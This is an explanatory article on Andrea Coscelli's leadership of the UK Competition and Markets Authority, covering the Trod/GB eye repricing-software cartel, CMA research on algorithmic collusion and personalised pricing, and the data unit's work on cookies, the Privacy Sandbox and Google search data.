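# Andrea Coscelli on algorithms, data and the CMA's technology capability

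## Coscelli, the CMA and the first pricing-software case, 2016 to 2018

Andrea Coscelli is an Italian-British economist who ran the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK body that enforces competition law and much of consumer law, from July 2016 to July 2022. He took a doctorate in economics at Stanford and was later a vice president at the consultancy Charles River Associates and director of economic analysis at Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. He joined the CMA in November 2013 to lead its work on markets and mergers. While he ran the CMA, firms increasingly let software set prices, rank products and choose which offers a customer saw, and the CMA had to work out what it could do about this with its existing powers.

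Those powers were of four kinds, which Coscelli described in *Staying ahead in a digital marketplace*, a speech the CMA published on 9 September 2016. Under competition law, the CMA can investigate and fine firms that agree not to compete. Under consumer law, it can act against unfair contract terms and misleading practices, although in 2016 it could not fine anyone for them. It reviews mergers to decide whether they would substantially lessen competition. It can also study a whole market and order changes, even if no firm has broken the law.

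The CMA's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), a paper for the OECD, defines an algorithm as software code that applies rules to data and produces an output. Algorithmic collusion is the use of pricing software to hold prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between people. Personalised pricing means charging customers different prices according to what the firm thinks each will pay, including through selective discounts.

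### Trod and GB eye

When Coscelli took over, the CMA was finishing a case about posters of Justin Bieber and One Direction. GB eye, a Sheffield company, produced posters and frames, which it sold to other retailers and, from about March 2010, directly to the public on Amazon's UK website. Trod, a Birmingham business that mainly sold toys, also bought posters from GB eye and resold them on Amazon. GB eye was therefore competing with its own customer, and by June 2010 Trod was complaining about it. The formal decision, the CMA's *Case 50223* (2016), relies heavily on the evidence of one GB eye employee. His evidence would be weak on its own because GB eye was seeking immunity, but emails from the time support it and Trod admitted the infringement.

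The employee first tried to placate Trod by easing off on price cuts. Orders fell from 416 on one Monday to 231 on the next. He then agreed instead with a senior figure at Trod that neither firm would undercut the other on Amazon's UK site unless a third seller was cheaper. On 25 March 2011 he told his colleagues that the two firms would aim for the same price, "put prices up and share the sales".

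GB eye tried to do this by hand for about three weeks, starting with 30 products. It had some 16,000 listings on Amazon, too many to check every day, and each side kept finding the other's prices below its own. The man at Trod wrote, "I guess I was right to wait and not trust you".

Trod and GB eye solved the labour problem with repricing software. Since November 2010 Trod had used a program that read competitors' prices on Amazon and adjusted Trod's own every 15 minutes, following Trod's rules for undercutting them. Trod added GB eye to the program's "ignore" list, which was for sellers it did not want to undercut. GB eye bought a different program and switched it on in mid-April 2011. Using Trod's Amazon seller number, GB eye set a rule that matched Trod's price whenever Trod was the cheapest seller. On 14 April the employee reported that GB eye now had the same price as Trod on 99 per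 cent of listings.

If Trod charged £3.99 for a poster and nobody was cheaper, GB eye's program also set £3.99. If a third seller offered the poster at £3.75, the arrangement allowed GB eye to undercut that seller by its original step of 25p, to £3.50, even though this left Trod dearer than GB eye. Buyers presumably fared worst on listings with no third seller. Trod's program had nobody left to undercut there, so Trod's price could rise to the maximum Trod had chosen, and GB eye's would follow it up to GB eye's own maximum. In June 2011 Trod complained that GB eye's prices for mini posters were too low, and the employee agreed to raise the maximum.

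GB eye reported the infringement to the CMA, which had not detected it by monitoring prices. The firm obtained provisional immunity on 16 July 2015 under a policy that can protect the first firm to confess from penalties. The CMA opened a formal investigation that September and searched Trod's premises on 1 December. *Online sales of posters and frames*, the CMA's public record of the case, shows that the agency timed its searches to coincide with searches by British police for the US Department of Justice, which had its own criminal investigation into sales of wall decor. Trod went into administration in March 2016 and admitted the infringement in July. The CMA issued its decision on 12 August.

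To set the fine, the CMA took 26 per cent of Trod's annual turnover in the affected products, which it put at between £200,000 and £400,000, and multiplied it by 4.25, the length of the infringement in years. It added 15 per cent because a senior manager was involved and deducted 5 per cent for co-operation. It then roughly halved the figure, to £204,214, in view of Trod's size and finances. A 20 per cent discount for settling brought the fine to £163,371. GB eye paid nothing. In December 2016 Trod's managing director, Daniel Aston, undertook not to act as a director of any UK company for five years.

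This was an ordinary cartel that used software. Two people made the agreement by telephone and email before GB eye owned a repricing program, and they would still have broken the law if they had kept changing prices by hand. An agreement between competitors not to undercut each other restricts competition by its nature, so the CMA did not have to prove that prices had risen. The programs applied fixed rules, and people corrected the rules when they failed. In August 2012, for example, Amazon changed the data it supplied to outside programs. GB eye's program could no longer identify Trod and began to undercut it by accident. Trod took GB eye off its ignore list, and prices started to fall. After weeks of argument, GB eye's employee set the program to match the lowest price on a listing, whoever was charging it.

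The software made some difference, though it is hard to say how much. The CMA counted it as a reason for a higher fine, because automated repricing made it harder for either firm to cheat on the other. That is plausible, but the emails also record a long series of accidental price cuts, and the arrangement seems to have survived them only because the two men kept talking. GB eye's employee set up the rules with help from his software supplier. The CMA considered investigating the supplier but decided that this was not a priority. Three months later, in *Amazon Marketplace online sellers fined £160k for price-fixing*, its advice for online traders, the CMA warned that software providers can also break competition law if they help clients carry out such agreements.

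### The 2016 speech

Coscelli, then acting chief executive, used the Trod case in his speech less than a month after the decision. He said competition authorities had to "stay alive to the potential" for repricing software to distort markets covertly, particularly as technologies became more "intelligent" and "self-learning". He approvingly quoted Bill Baer, who had until recently headed antitrust enforcement in the United States and had promised not to tolerate anti-competitive conduct, whether it happened "in a smoke-filled room" or through complex pricing algorithms. The warning takes up one paragraph of a long speech. Coscelli gave no example of a self-learning program that had fixed a price, and Trod's software was not one.

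Most of the speech was about when a regulator should step in. Coscelli asked whether authorities should set "the rules of the road" in advance (ex ante) or wait until problems arose, and he favoured waiting. He said detailed ex ante rules risked "ossification" and the "hard-wiring of the status quo". They could also protect established firms from newcomers, which is why the CMA had argued against some proposed rules for minicabs in London and Liverpool. He thought old principles would work in new markets if the CMA applied them with some imagination.

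He supported this with cases. The CMA had fined a supplier of commercial fridges and a supplier of bathroom fittings almost £3 million in total for stopping retailers from discounting online. Apple and Google had changed how customers authorise payments inside apps after pressure from the CMA and enforcers abroad. The UK authorities had also been able to review Facebook's purchase of Instagram and Google's purchase of Waze, although neither target had much revenue, because the UK's merger rules cover the merging firms' share of supply as well as their turnover. This last example is weaker than it sounds, because both deals went ahead and the power to review a merger is of little use if the authority cannot tell which small firm would have grown into a serious competitor.

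Coscelli wanted the law changed so that the courts or the CMA could fine firms that broke consumer law. He also wanted the CMA to build up its own digital expertise, and it went on to hire data scientists. His case-by-case approach could still lead to quite prescriptive rules. After investigating retail banking, the CMA required banks to adopt a common standard, Open Banking, by early 2018 so that customers could share their account data with other firms. He opposed detailed regulation before anyone had investigated a market and found a problem. He accepted that under this approach intervention could come too late for a small business fighting a "well-funded" opponent, and he later came to support ex ante regulation of the most powerful digital firms.

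### The 2018 working paper

The speech left open whether software could raise prices without an agreement. The CMA's economists examined this question in *Pricing algorithms* (2018), an unsigned working paper. They reviewed existing research, asked other competition authorities about their experience, spoke to two firms that sold pricing services to Amazon traders, and ran some tests of their own. According to its official web page, *Pricing algorithms research, collusion and personalised pricing* (2018), the paper contains no legal analysis, so it does not settle whether collusion without an agreement would be unlawful.

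The CMA found that pricing software was widely used online. It cited research by Chen and colleagues (2016), who had followed 1,641 best-selling products on Amazon and identified about 500 sellers who were probably using such software. A very odd price is not good evidence of collusion, because the software can produce one without a cartel. In 2011 one seller's program priced a biology textbook at 1.27059 times a second seller's price, while the second seller's program charged 0.9983 times the first's. Each full round multiplied the price by about 1.268, and the book reached $23 million before one of the sellers noticed.

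The CMA distinguished two concerns. The first was that software could help sustain a cartel that people had already agreed to form, and it cited Trod as a "classic" case. Software detects price cuts quickly, makes fewer mistakes about competitors' prices, and leaves salespeople less room to offer unapproved discounts. The second was that prices might rise even though each firm set its own. Following the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, the economists described three ways this could happen. Competitors might use the same supplier to set their prices, which is known as hub and spoke, they might each use pricing rules simple enough for the others to predict, or their programs might learn without instruction that high prices are profitable. The CMA thought hub and spoke was the most immediate risk, because it requires only that firms adopt the same pricing model, and said it was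 unclear how likely the other two were.

The CMA's main doubt was about incentives. A firm whose competitors all charge a high price can still gain by undercutting them, and using a pricing program does not remove that incentive, because the firm can change the program. Many simulations in which programs reached high prices had assumed that firms would not change the programs. Salcedo (2016), an exception that the CMA discussed, also modelled firms' choice of program. In that model, profits were close to monopoly levels when customers arrived often and firms could seldom revise their programs. But each firm also had to be able to decode the others' programs, which the CMA considered a very strong assumption.

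Speed, by contrast, discourages undercutting, because a firm gains almost nothing if competitors respond before many customers have bought. But the temptation to cheat remains if firms can rewrite their pricing rules as easily as they can change a price. If they can't, each is in effect committed to its rules, and high prices become easier to sustain.

The CMA was accordingly tentative about which markets were at risk. It thought software was most likely to help collusion where collusion was already fairly easy, in markets with few sellers, near-identical products, visible prices and frequent price changes. There, software might be the "last piece of the puzzle". The CMA thought it less likely than not that software could sustain collusion in markets that were highly competitive, or that had many competitors, very different products and easy entry. An Amazon poster listing falls between the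 two, with identical goods and public prices but little to stop a third seller from entering at a lower price. In *Algorithms* (January 2021), the CMA called collusion "an increasingly significant risk" as pricing software grew more complex.

The economists ran their own tests for personalised pricing in October 2017. They checked three products on each of ten websites, including Amazon, Tesco, Ryanair and Booking.com. Using different computers at the same moment, they compared the prices shown on Windows and on a Mac, to customers who had logged in and those who had not, and to visitors who came directly and those who came through a comparison or cashback site. They made at least 90 comparisons and repeated any that showed a difference.

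The CMA reported "very little evidence of personalised pricing". Some sites advertised discounts for members, and in one comparison, the same car hire on the travel site Opodo cost £11, or 9 per cent, more through a cashback link. The order and number of search results did vary, sometimes enough to lead customers to different choices. Mystery shoppers for the European Commission had similarly found that 61 per cent of 160 sites personalised the ranking of offers, but that prices differed in only 6 per cent of tests, with a median difference below 1.6 per cent.

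The economists also thought it very unlikely that personalised pricing and collusion without an agreement would occur in the same market, because a firm cannot police prices that its competitors offer in private.

The tests could not show that personalised pricing was rare. The economists regularly cleared the browsers' cookies so that retailers would not notice the experiment, but this also removed much of the browsing history that a retailer might use to guess what a customer would pay. The CMA conceded that changing one factor at a time would probably not expose a firm that combined several. It left out purchase history because building convincing customer profiles would have cost too much, and it left out location partly because it had no IP addresses outside London.

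## Building the data unit, 2017 to 2022

In October 2017, the CMA's economists had learned little about retailers' pricing by looking at websites from the outside. In November Coscelli, by then the permanent chief executive, announced that the CMA would set up a team of data scientists, computer experts and economists. He told the Financial Times that "some companies have a lot of internal knowledge that we don't necessarily have" and that technology was changing very fast, according to a summary in Competition Policy International's *UK*. He also expected Brexit to bring the CMA "big digital cases" then handled by the European Commission. Digital work already took up much more of the CMA's time than it had five years earlier. "In many ways we follow the economy and we follow technology," he said in the same interview, a remark also quoted in The Register's *It's 2017 and the UK's competition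 watchdog just got a data-tech team* (2017).

Coscelli described the job of leading the team as the first of its kind in Europe. He said in DataIQ's *UK competition authority hunts first chief data officer* that firms' growing use of data created "new competition policy concerns, as well as opportunities". In May 2018 the CMA appointed Stefan Hunt, an economist who had founded a similar unit at the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator (CMA, 2018). The CMA expected him to manage about 10 people.

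Hunt dates the launch of the Data, Technology and Analytics (DaTA) unit to February 2019. By May the CMA had recruited 15 data scientists, and *Tech insights and agile working in the DaTA Unit* (CMA, 2019) reports a team of 20 data scientists and engineers that October. By June 2022 the unit had almost 50 people. Some of this growth came from moving existing CMA work into the unit, such as recovering evidence from seized devices and sorting documents. About 25 of the staff worked with case teams, alongside roughly 100 economists.

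Hunt had assumed that data scientists would want to join investigations into Google and Facebook, but most wanted to write code and analyse data and had little interest in meetings or qualitative work. He therefore created a separate "technology insight" team of people who understood the technology and were interested in the cases. Hiring junior staff was easier than he had expected, but he struggled to find managers who knew both technology and competition policy.

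### Five kinds of work

In *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies*, Hunt (2022) divided the unit's work into expert advice, data acquisition and analysis, software tools, behavioural science, and research. He thought advice brought the highest return on staff time. The paper gives his own views, not the CMA's.

One example was Meta's takeover of Giphy, a supplier of animated images that rival social media apps also used. The CMA wanted to know whether Giphy's data would help Meta compete against those rivals. A data scientist studied the code that Giphy supplied to other apps, the information Giphy could collect through it, and Giphy's internal documents. The CMA found that Meta might be able to track usage trends on individual competing apps in real time, though with some imprecision. The inquiry still had to decide how much this ability mattered.

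During the Covid pandemic, the unit sorted complaints sent to the CMA. In March 2020 the CMA put a complaints form online in response to sudden price rises and cancelled holidays and events. It received more than 5,000 complaints a week for several weeks, and over 15,000 in the busiest. Much of this was free text, so the data scientists wrote software to identify the product in each complaint and assign the business to a sector, using complaints that people had already labelled by hand as examples. The CMA used the results to choose which traders to pursue, opened several consumer cases, and checked whether complaints fell after it intervened.

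Merging companies now send the CMA their documents through the Evidence Submission Portal, another of the unit's products. The portal checks the format of the files and prepares them for review, so case teams can start reading after one day instead of four. The CMA could previously handle a few hundred thousand documents in a case, but it took in more than seven million for Nvidia's proposed purchase of the chip designer Arm. The unit also built software to detect resale price maintenance, in which suppliers dictate the prices that shops charge. The program collects prices from websites and flags suspicious patterns for case officers. Hunt gives no figures for how many cases it found or how often it was wrong.

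The behavioural science team, which grew from three people in early 2020 to six by 2022, worked on subscriptions that renew automatically. In the cases on McAfee and Norton antivirus software, they examined emails, websites and notifications to see how default renewal and difficult cancellation affected customers. They also advised on how to measure the effect of changes the firms had made and which promises the CMA should accept from the firms.

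Research began with the January 2021 paper on algorithms. In April 2022 the behavioural team published two papers on online choice architecture (how websites and apps present options to people) and listed 21 practices that could cause harm. Other staff followed new technologies, including cloud computing and the metaverse, to give the CMA early warning of possible cases.

Hunt was assessing his own unit, and most of his evidence is his own judgement. The three days saved by the portal were measured, but for the advice he ranks highest he offers only examples of cases that moved faster or changed direction. He quotes Bill Kovacic, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who ranked this kind of change among the top five developments in competition in thirty years. Kovacic was not fully independent, since he had until recently been a non-executive director of the CMA. Hunt is franker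 about the unit's weaknesses. Its developers had not shown colleagues early versions of their tools soon enough, and its staff could give most digital cases only a little of their time.

The unit was fairly large by international standards. Australia's competition authority had a data analysis unit of 19 people in 2022, the Dutch authority had around 20 data scientists, and the French authority had started its digital unit with five people in January 2020. The CMA's roughly 25 case-facing staff are probably a better comparison than its headline total of almost 50. Some authorities had moved earlier than the CMA in certain areas. The Dutch had hired their first data scientist in 2016, and several authorities already had BidViewer, a Danish program that searches public tenders for signs of cartels, when the CMA was only starting to use it in 2022.

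Academic work on regulators in general supports some of Hunt's optimism. *Charting a way forward for the use of data science* (Graef, Laitenberger and Prüfer, 2024) found that regulators had been able to adapt their organisations to use these methods and, like Hunt, favoured sharing tools between agencies. It also pointed out that web scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, usually captures only public, current information. A program for detecting resale price maintenance can therefore show that shops' prices move together, but investigators still need evidence that a supplier pressured the shops.

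### What advertisers pay for cookies

The unit's first large case was the CMA's study of online platforms and digital advertising, which ran from July 2019 to July 2020. One question was how much more valuable an advertisement becomes when advertisers can track people across the web. They do much of this tracking with third-party cookies, small pieces of data that a company other than the website's owner stores in a visitor's browser and can read again on other sites.

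In an experiment in the summer of 2019, Google took a random sample of advertising slots and blocked access to cookie information for half of them. The CMA obtained the UK data, which covered a few million slots, and corrected for problems in the way Google had selected them. Four CMA staff members estimated in *Opening the Black Box* (Thornton, Jenkins and colleagues, 2020) that blocking cookies cut publishers' average revenue by around 70 per cent. The loss was larger for users with older cookies, about whom advertisers probably knew more. In its interim report, the CMA had estimated the loss from untargeted advertising at 50 to 65 per cent, as the digital advertising trade body IAB UK (2020) noted in its response.

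Hunt's paper gives the 70 per cent figure in two incompatible ways. In one place he says that targeting raised the price of advertising by roughly 70 per cent, and in another that blocking cookies reduced publishers' revenue by 70 per cent. If a slot earns £1 with cookies and 30p without them, cookies have raised its revenue by about 233 per cent. A 70 per cent price rise would correspond to a fall of only about 41 per cent if cookies were blocked. Thornton and colleagues' account supports the 70 per cent fall in revenue, so the "70 per cent price rise" looks like a mistake.

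The fall is also a short-run estimate. Advertisers in the experiment could spend their money on other slots where cookies still worked, so the experiment could not measure what would happen if cookies disappeared everywhere. Advertisers would then have to adapt, perhaps by choosing slots according to the subject of the page, and publishers might lose much less.

The study's data did not support every complaint against Google. News publishers suspected it of taking hidden fees as it passed money from advertisers to websites. The CMA examined several billion bids from one week in March 2020 and found that Google kept about 30 per cent of what advertisers spent when its services were used at both ends of the sale. This was in line with other estimates or slightly below them, and the CMA found no clear evidence of the hidden fee publishers had described.

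### The Privacy Sandbox case

Google announced in early 2020 that its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party cookies. It planned to replace them with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox. Chrome would work out a person's interests from the sites they visited and let advertisers target those interests without identifying the person. Advertisers would receive delayed and deliberately imprecise reports, so they could tell that someone had seen an advertisement and bought the product, but not who.

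The CMA feared that Google would restrict tracking by its competitors but keep the ability to track people itself. It also thought Google could use its control of Chrome to favour its own advertising business, and that users would have little real choice about how Google used their data. In 2016 Coscelli had preferred to wait for problems to arise, but the CMA opened this investigation in January 2021, while Google was still planning the restrictions.

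On 11 February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google. Google agreed to consult other companies on the design of the tools, to involve the CMA and the UK's data protection regulator, and not to discriminate against competing advertising businesses. It also accepted limits on its use of data after the cookies were gone, and a standstill period before removing them while the CMA decided whether to reopen the case. By June 2022 three of the DaTA unit's staff were working in the case team. They attended the important meetings with the companies and helped economists check that the tests of the new tools would be informative.

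The tests suggested that publishers were right to worry. According to PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results*, the tools recovered at most half of the losses from restricting cookies. One academic study found that a Sandbox tool recovered 46 per cent of lost clicks. Another tester put the recovery at 17 per cent of spending, though this figure included ad slots that could not yet use the tools.

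Google then abandoned the plan in stages. In July 2024 it said it would keep third-party cookies and show Chrome users a prompt asking whether to restrict them. In April 2025 it dropped the prompt, and in May it asked the CMA to release it from its commitments. All fifteen organisations that responded to the CMA's consultation opposed this. They feared Google could change its mind again or restrict tracking in another way, such as by encouraging people to use Chrome's private browsing mode.

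The CMA (2025) released Google from its commitments on 17 October 2025. It reasoned that its concerns had depended on the removal of cookies and that it had no evidence Google was planning the changes respondents feared. The same day, Google said it was retiring several of the main Sandbox tools.

The outcome is hard to count as a clear success or failure. The commitments gave competitors a say in tools that Google might otherwise have designed without them, and publishers kept the cookies they depended on. But Google never reached the standstill period, so the CMA never had to use its strongest safeguard, and Chrome users were still subject to the tracking that the project was supposed to limit. Hunt had written in 2022 that the case would affect billions of people because Google would make the changes worldwide, but Google never made the central change.

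### Rare searches on Google and Bing

In its advertising study, the CMA wanted to know how much more "click-and-query" data Google had than its main competitor, Microsoft's Bing. Search engines learn from this data, which records what people searched for and what they did with the results. The CMA obtained records of every UK search on both engines during one week in 2020. Because searches can contain names and addresses, it received the text only in hashed form. Hashing turns text into an unreadable string of characters, but the same text always gives the same string, so analysts could tell when a search on Google matched one on Bing without knowing what the words were.

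According to the CMA's *Appendix I*, Google's records contained between 3 and 4 billion searches and Bing's between 100 and 200 million. Google had about 16 times as many different queries as Bing. Nearly all of the most common queries appeared on both engines. Bing had received about a quarter of the searches in the middle of Google's frequency range, but only 0.95 per cent of those in the rarest 30 per cent. Google had received over 30 per cent of Bing's rarest searches. The CMA got almost the same result when it defined a rare query as one that an engine received only once or twice in the week.

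Hunt's conclusion that Google had "over 30 times better data" on rare queries goes too far, because the gap between the percentages largely reflects how many more distinct queries Google saw. Across the whole week, the queries that both engines had seen made up 2.1 per cent of Google's distinct queries and 33.5 per cent of Bing's. Both figures count the same shared queries, so the second is 16 times the first because Google's list is 16 times as long. The CMA also compared the text before either engine had corrected the spelling, and it expected corrected text to show more overlap.

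The comparison shows that Bing had few examples of many rare searches, but not how much this worsened its results. In one of Google's tests, UK users preferred Google's results for 21 per cent of queries and Bing's for 1.5 per cent, and saw little difference for the rest. A Microsoft test that hid the brand names found the two almost level. Neither test separated rare queries from common ones.

Google accepted that extra data might help with rare queries but said there were often better ways to improve the results, such as correcting misspellings. It pointed out that Bing's query volume had doubled after a 2010 deal with Yahoo without making its results more relevant. The CMA replied that Bing was still far smaller than Google after the deal, and that a large volume of searches also helps engineers test new technology. Independent research later supported the CMA on the main point. *How Important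 Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, by Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, found that a small search engine's algorithm could produce results of similar quality to Google's if it had enough data. Rare queries explained the overall difference in quality, and an experiment that kept the algorithm the same confirmed this.

The obvious remedy was to make Google share click-and-query data with its competitors. The CMA's *Appendix V* considered how this might work. Google suggested offering data from Google Trends, its public service on the popularity of searches, but Trends leaves out the rarest queries, which were the ones competitors lacked. Queries would also be of limited use without the clicks that followed. Google warned that competitors could copy its results if they had both, and Mojeek, a small competing search engine, shared this concern. DuckDuckGo, another competitor,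 thought more competition would give Google a stronger reason to innovate.

Privacy was the harder problem. In 2006 AOL released 20 million searches by 650,000 users under random ID numbers, and people identified some of the users from what they had typed. The CMA thought Google could avoid this by removing all identifiers, giving only rough locations and never linking one person's searches together. That would deal with much of the risk in the AOL release, but the rare queries that would help competitors most are also the hardest to make anonymous, because a single unusual search can contain a name or an address.

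The CMA left the design of any such remedy to a future Digital Markets Unit, which would set rules in advance for the most powerful digital firms. The CMA has since given Google's search business strategic market status, the legal designation that allows it to impose such rules, and in early 2026 it was consulting on the first of them. The consumer group Which? (2026) broadly supported the proposals but asked the CMA to prioritise further data-sharing requirements. KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, was more critical, saying in March that the proposed rules would do little to give competing search engines the data they needed.

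## What the January 2021 paper said about harm

The DaTA unit's first research paper, *Algorithms*, came out on 19 January 2021. Hunt called it "essentially a literature review", organised for competition authorities to use. It centres on theories of harm, which explain how a practice would damage competition or consumers and which investigators can test against evidence. The CMA sorted them into four groups: direct harm to consumers, exclusion of competitors, collusion, and ineffective oversight by platforms. The CMA looked at whole algorithmic systems, meaning the code together with its data, objectives and the way people use it. It did not work out which UK laws would apply to each harm.

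The range of harms was deliberate, because Hunt thought competition specialists had concentrated on price collusion, while harms that might already be having more impact "had not received due attention". His examples were platforms that unduly favour their own products and sites that personalise rankings unfairly. He did not measure the damage from either, but the OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) gives him some support. By then, most enforcement cases about algorithms concerned platforms favouring their own products, and there were few or no cases based on other theories of harm. Case counts are only a rough guide to harm, because authorities find it easier to investigate one firm's algorithm than the interaction of several.

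Coscelli gave the opening address at the CMA's event on the paper on 25 January 2021, and the CMA released it as a video. Two weeks later, in *Ahead of the curve*, a lecture for the Australian competition authority, he named algorithmic collusion as one of the "new guises" in which restrictions on competition were returning. The others were self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it, and takeovers of young competitors. He also listed ways online firms manipulate choices, such as fake reviews and scarcity messages. He did not mention personalised pricing or explain how algorithmic collusion would work. The detailed arguments on both subjects are in the CMA's unsigned paper.

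### Personalised pricing

Personalised pricing can help buyers or hurt them, depending on what the seller would otherwise have charged. Suppose a product costs 2 to supply, and one buyer would pay 10 for it and another 5. A seller that must charge one price does best at 10, which brings one sale and a profit of 8. A price of 5 would bring two sales but a profit of only 6. If it can charge them different prices, the seller sells to the first buyer at 10 and the second at 5, for a total profit of 11. The second buyer now gets the product, and the first is no worse off.

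If the second buyer would pay 8 instead of 5, the best single price is 8. The seller makes 12, and the first buyer pays 2 less than the product is worth to them. With personal prices of 10 and 8, the seller makes 14. It sells no more than before, and the 2 the first buyer would have saved goes to the seller as profit.

Even in the first case the seller keeps the whole benefit, because the second buyer pays exactly what the product is worth to them. Buyers do better when the seller cannot guess so precisely what they would pay, or when it has competitors. If another shop would sell to the first buyer at 6, nobody can charge that buyer 10. The CMA was therefore more worried about personalised pricing where competition was weak. Drawing on earlier work by the Office of Fair Trading, it also saw warning signs in pricing that customers cannot see or understand and in pricing that costs firms a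 lot to run. It gave the example of the office-supplies chain Staples, whose website allegedly showed different prices depending on how close a customer was to a competitor's shop. The CMA expected customers with more alternatives to pay less.

Competition can also suffer. A new firm can use targeted discounts to win customers who would otherwise find switching too much trouble. But an established firm can use the same data to predict which customers are about to leave and cut prices only for them. Driving out a newcomer this way costs less than cutting prices for everyone. The CMA presented this as a theoretical possibility and had no actual example of it.

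Evidence in 2021 indicated that few online retailers personalised their advertised prices. The European Commission had told an OECD committee that nobody had found the practice on any significant scale in the EU. The charity Citizens Advice had reached a similar conclusion in 2018 about energy, water, telecoms and post, but warned that this could change quickly. The CMA suspected that firms feared a bad reaction from customers and might therefore choose methods that were harder to spot. Tech Monitor reported that Kate Brand, the CMA's director of data science, said at a CMA event that firms personalising prices would be unlikely to say so. Another speaker, the computer scientist Christo Wilson, said several businesses had told him they planned to introduce personalised prices.

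The paper's best evidence of harm came from home and motor insurance. The Financial Conduct Authority found that some insurers used complex techniques to identify customers who were likely to renew, and raised those customers' prices every year. The increases could reach 100 per cent or more over time and fell disproportionately on older people. Many customers paying very high prices did not know it. The CMA's website tests in 2017 would have missed these increases because they happened at renewal.

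Some of the other examples are much weaker. In 2016 Uber's head of economic research said that people were more likely to accept higher "surge" fares when their phone was nearly out of battery. This does not show that Uber charged people more when their battery was low.

A firm can also get much of the effect of personalised pricing without changing a price. Suppose a travel site offers everyone the same two hotels, one at £80 and one at £120, but lists the more expensive one first for customers it thinks are well off. Some of them will take the first hotel they see and pay more than they would have if the cheaper one had come first. This is called price steering, and anyone who checks only whether prices differ will miss it. The Commission's mystery shoppers had found personalised ranking on most of the shopping sites they visited. Those sites had the means to steer customers, but the finding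 doesn't show that they did, because sites also personalise rankings to show people things they want.

### Rankings, exclusion and poor oversight

Rankings can mislead people without any personalisation, because customers tend to choose options near the top of a list. The CMA had found that some hotel-booking sites let the commission a hotel paid affect its place in the results without making this clear. Someone comparing hotels could easily have mistaken the order for a recommendation. The companies promised the CMA that they would disclose the effect of commission. Some sites also displayed messages such as "X other people are viewing this hotel right now", when those people might have been looking at different dates.

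Discrimination is another of these direct harms, and it can be unintentional. When Amazon expanded free same-day delivery in the United States in 2016, it gave priority to areas with many Prime subscribers. This left out predominantly black neighbourhoods, including some that were surrounded by areas Amazon served. Online advertising can have a similar effect. Advertisers compete harder to reach women, which makes them more expensive to reach, so a system that buys as many views as possible for a fixed budget will tend to show an advertisement for science careers to more men than women.

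The paper's main example of excluding competitors was Google Shopping. Google's algorithms for keeping poor-quality sites out of its top search results pushed competing price-comparison services down the page. The European Commission found in 2017 that Google had exempted its own comparison service from these algorithms and displayed it prominently. Changes to an algorithm can also hurt businesses when the platform isn't trying to exclude competitors. News publishers told the CMA that unexpected changes to Google Search and Facebook's News Feed had reduced their readership and revenue.

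The last group covers platforms that claim to use an algorithm to deal with a problem when outsiders cannot tell whether it works. Amazon said it used machine learning to block fake reviews, but Which? still found thousands of fake or suspicious ones. Facebook reported removing seven million instances of hate speech in the third quarter of 2019, but nobody can judge that result without knowing how many it missed. Platforms have some reason to do this work well, because people may otherwise stop trusting them, but a platform that requires customers to buy a product before reviewing it also earns money from fake reviews.

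### How collusion could last

The CMA's economists had argued in 2018 that fast reactions discourage undercutting, and a simple example shows how much the delay before a reaction can matter. Suppose two sellers each earn 5 a day at a high price. If one undercuts, it takes the whole market and earns 10 a day until the other reacts. After that, they compete on price and both earn nothing. The daily discount factor, d, is what 1 earned tomorrow is worth today, and k is the number of days before the other seller reacts.

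Keeping to the high price is worth 5 + 5d + 5d² + …, or 5/(1 − d). Undercutting brings in 10 a day for the k days until the other seller reacts, which is worth 10(1 − d^k)/(1 − d). Collusion therefore holds if d^k is at least 1/2. At d = 0.9, keeping to the high price is worth 50. If the other seller reacts after one day, undercutting is worth only 10, so collusion holds. If the reaction takes seven days, d^k falls to about 0.48 and undercutting is worth about 52, so collusion fails.

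The example exaggerates the importance of speed. A discount factor of 0.9 means that money loses a tenth of its value every day, which makes sense only if the sellers expect their arrangement to collapse soon. At 0.999, a seller would have to undercut unnoticed for almost 700 days before doing so became profitable. Faster reactions matter most where sellers are impatient or expect a new competitor to disrupt the market anyway.

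This arithmetic doesn't explain how the sellers first arrive at a high price. The CMA described three ways, all of which were also in its 2018 working paper. Sellers can use software to enforce an agreement, as Trod and GB eye did; they can share a pricing supplier; or their programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between firms, which is called autonomous tacit collusion. Software can also enforce restrictions other than price-fixing. One online travel agency alleged in 2019 that Booking.com and Expedia were demoting hotels that offered cheaper rooms on competing sites, which would discourage hotels from discounting anywhere.

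Competitors that share a pricing supplier may pass information to each other through it. Amazon offers a pricing tool to the sellers on its site, and some platforms that match customers with service providers set the price themselves. The CMA called it an open question whether such tools work out the best price for each user separately. Tech Monitor reported that Ariel Ezrachi said at the CMA event that some suppliers promised their clients price wars would be less likely. A client can have innocent reasons for wanting that, but price wars benefit customers.

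The CMA said it was not yet clear that authorities could object to a shared supplier, or to autonomous tacit collusion, if the firms had no direct contact and no common intention. No one knew how many firms used advanced pricing software, either. In a 2017 European Commission inquiry, about 28 per cent of respondents used software to track prices and then adjusted their own. A 2019 Portuguese survey found that about 8 per cent of firms used pricing algorithms.

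### Simulated sellers and German petrol stations

The paper's main evidence that programs could learn to collude was a simulation by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, published in the American Economic Review as *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In it, sellers competed repeatedly in a standard economic model of a market with few firms, and each set its prices by Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the profit each price will eventually bring in each situation. It tries a price, corrects the estimate based on what it earns, and comes to rely on the prices that have done best.

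The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one program cut its price, the others responded with a period of low prices and then gradually returned to high ones. Calvano and colleagues concluded from this response that the programs were colluding. High prices alone could have meant that the programs had never discovered that undercutting paid. The result held when the number of sellers changed and when sellers differed in their costs and demand.

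The temporary punishment is milder than the permanent price war in the earlier example, but it can be enough to deter undercutting. With d = 0.9 and a reaction after one day, undercutting earns the seller an extra 5 on the first day. The next two days without profit cost it the equivalent of 8.55, so it would do better to leave its price alone.

This would be harder to learn in a real market. The CMA noted that the programs needed many rounds of experimentation in a stable market. A shop that let a program experiment for that long would lose money on bad prices, and its costs or competitors might change before the program finished learning.

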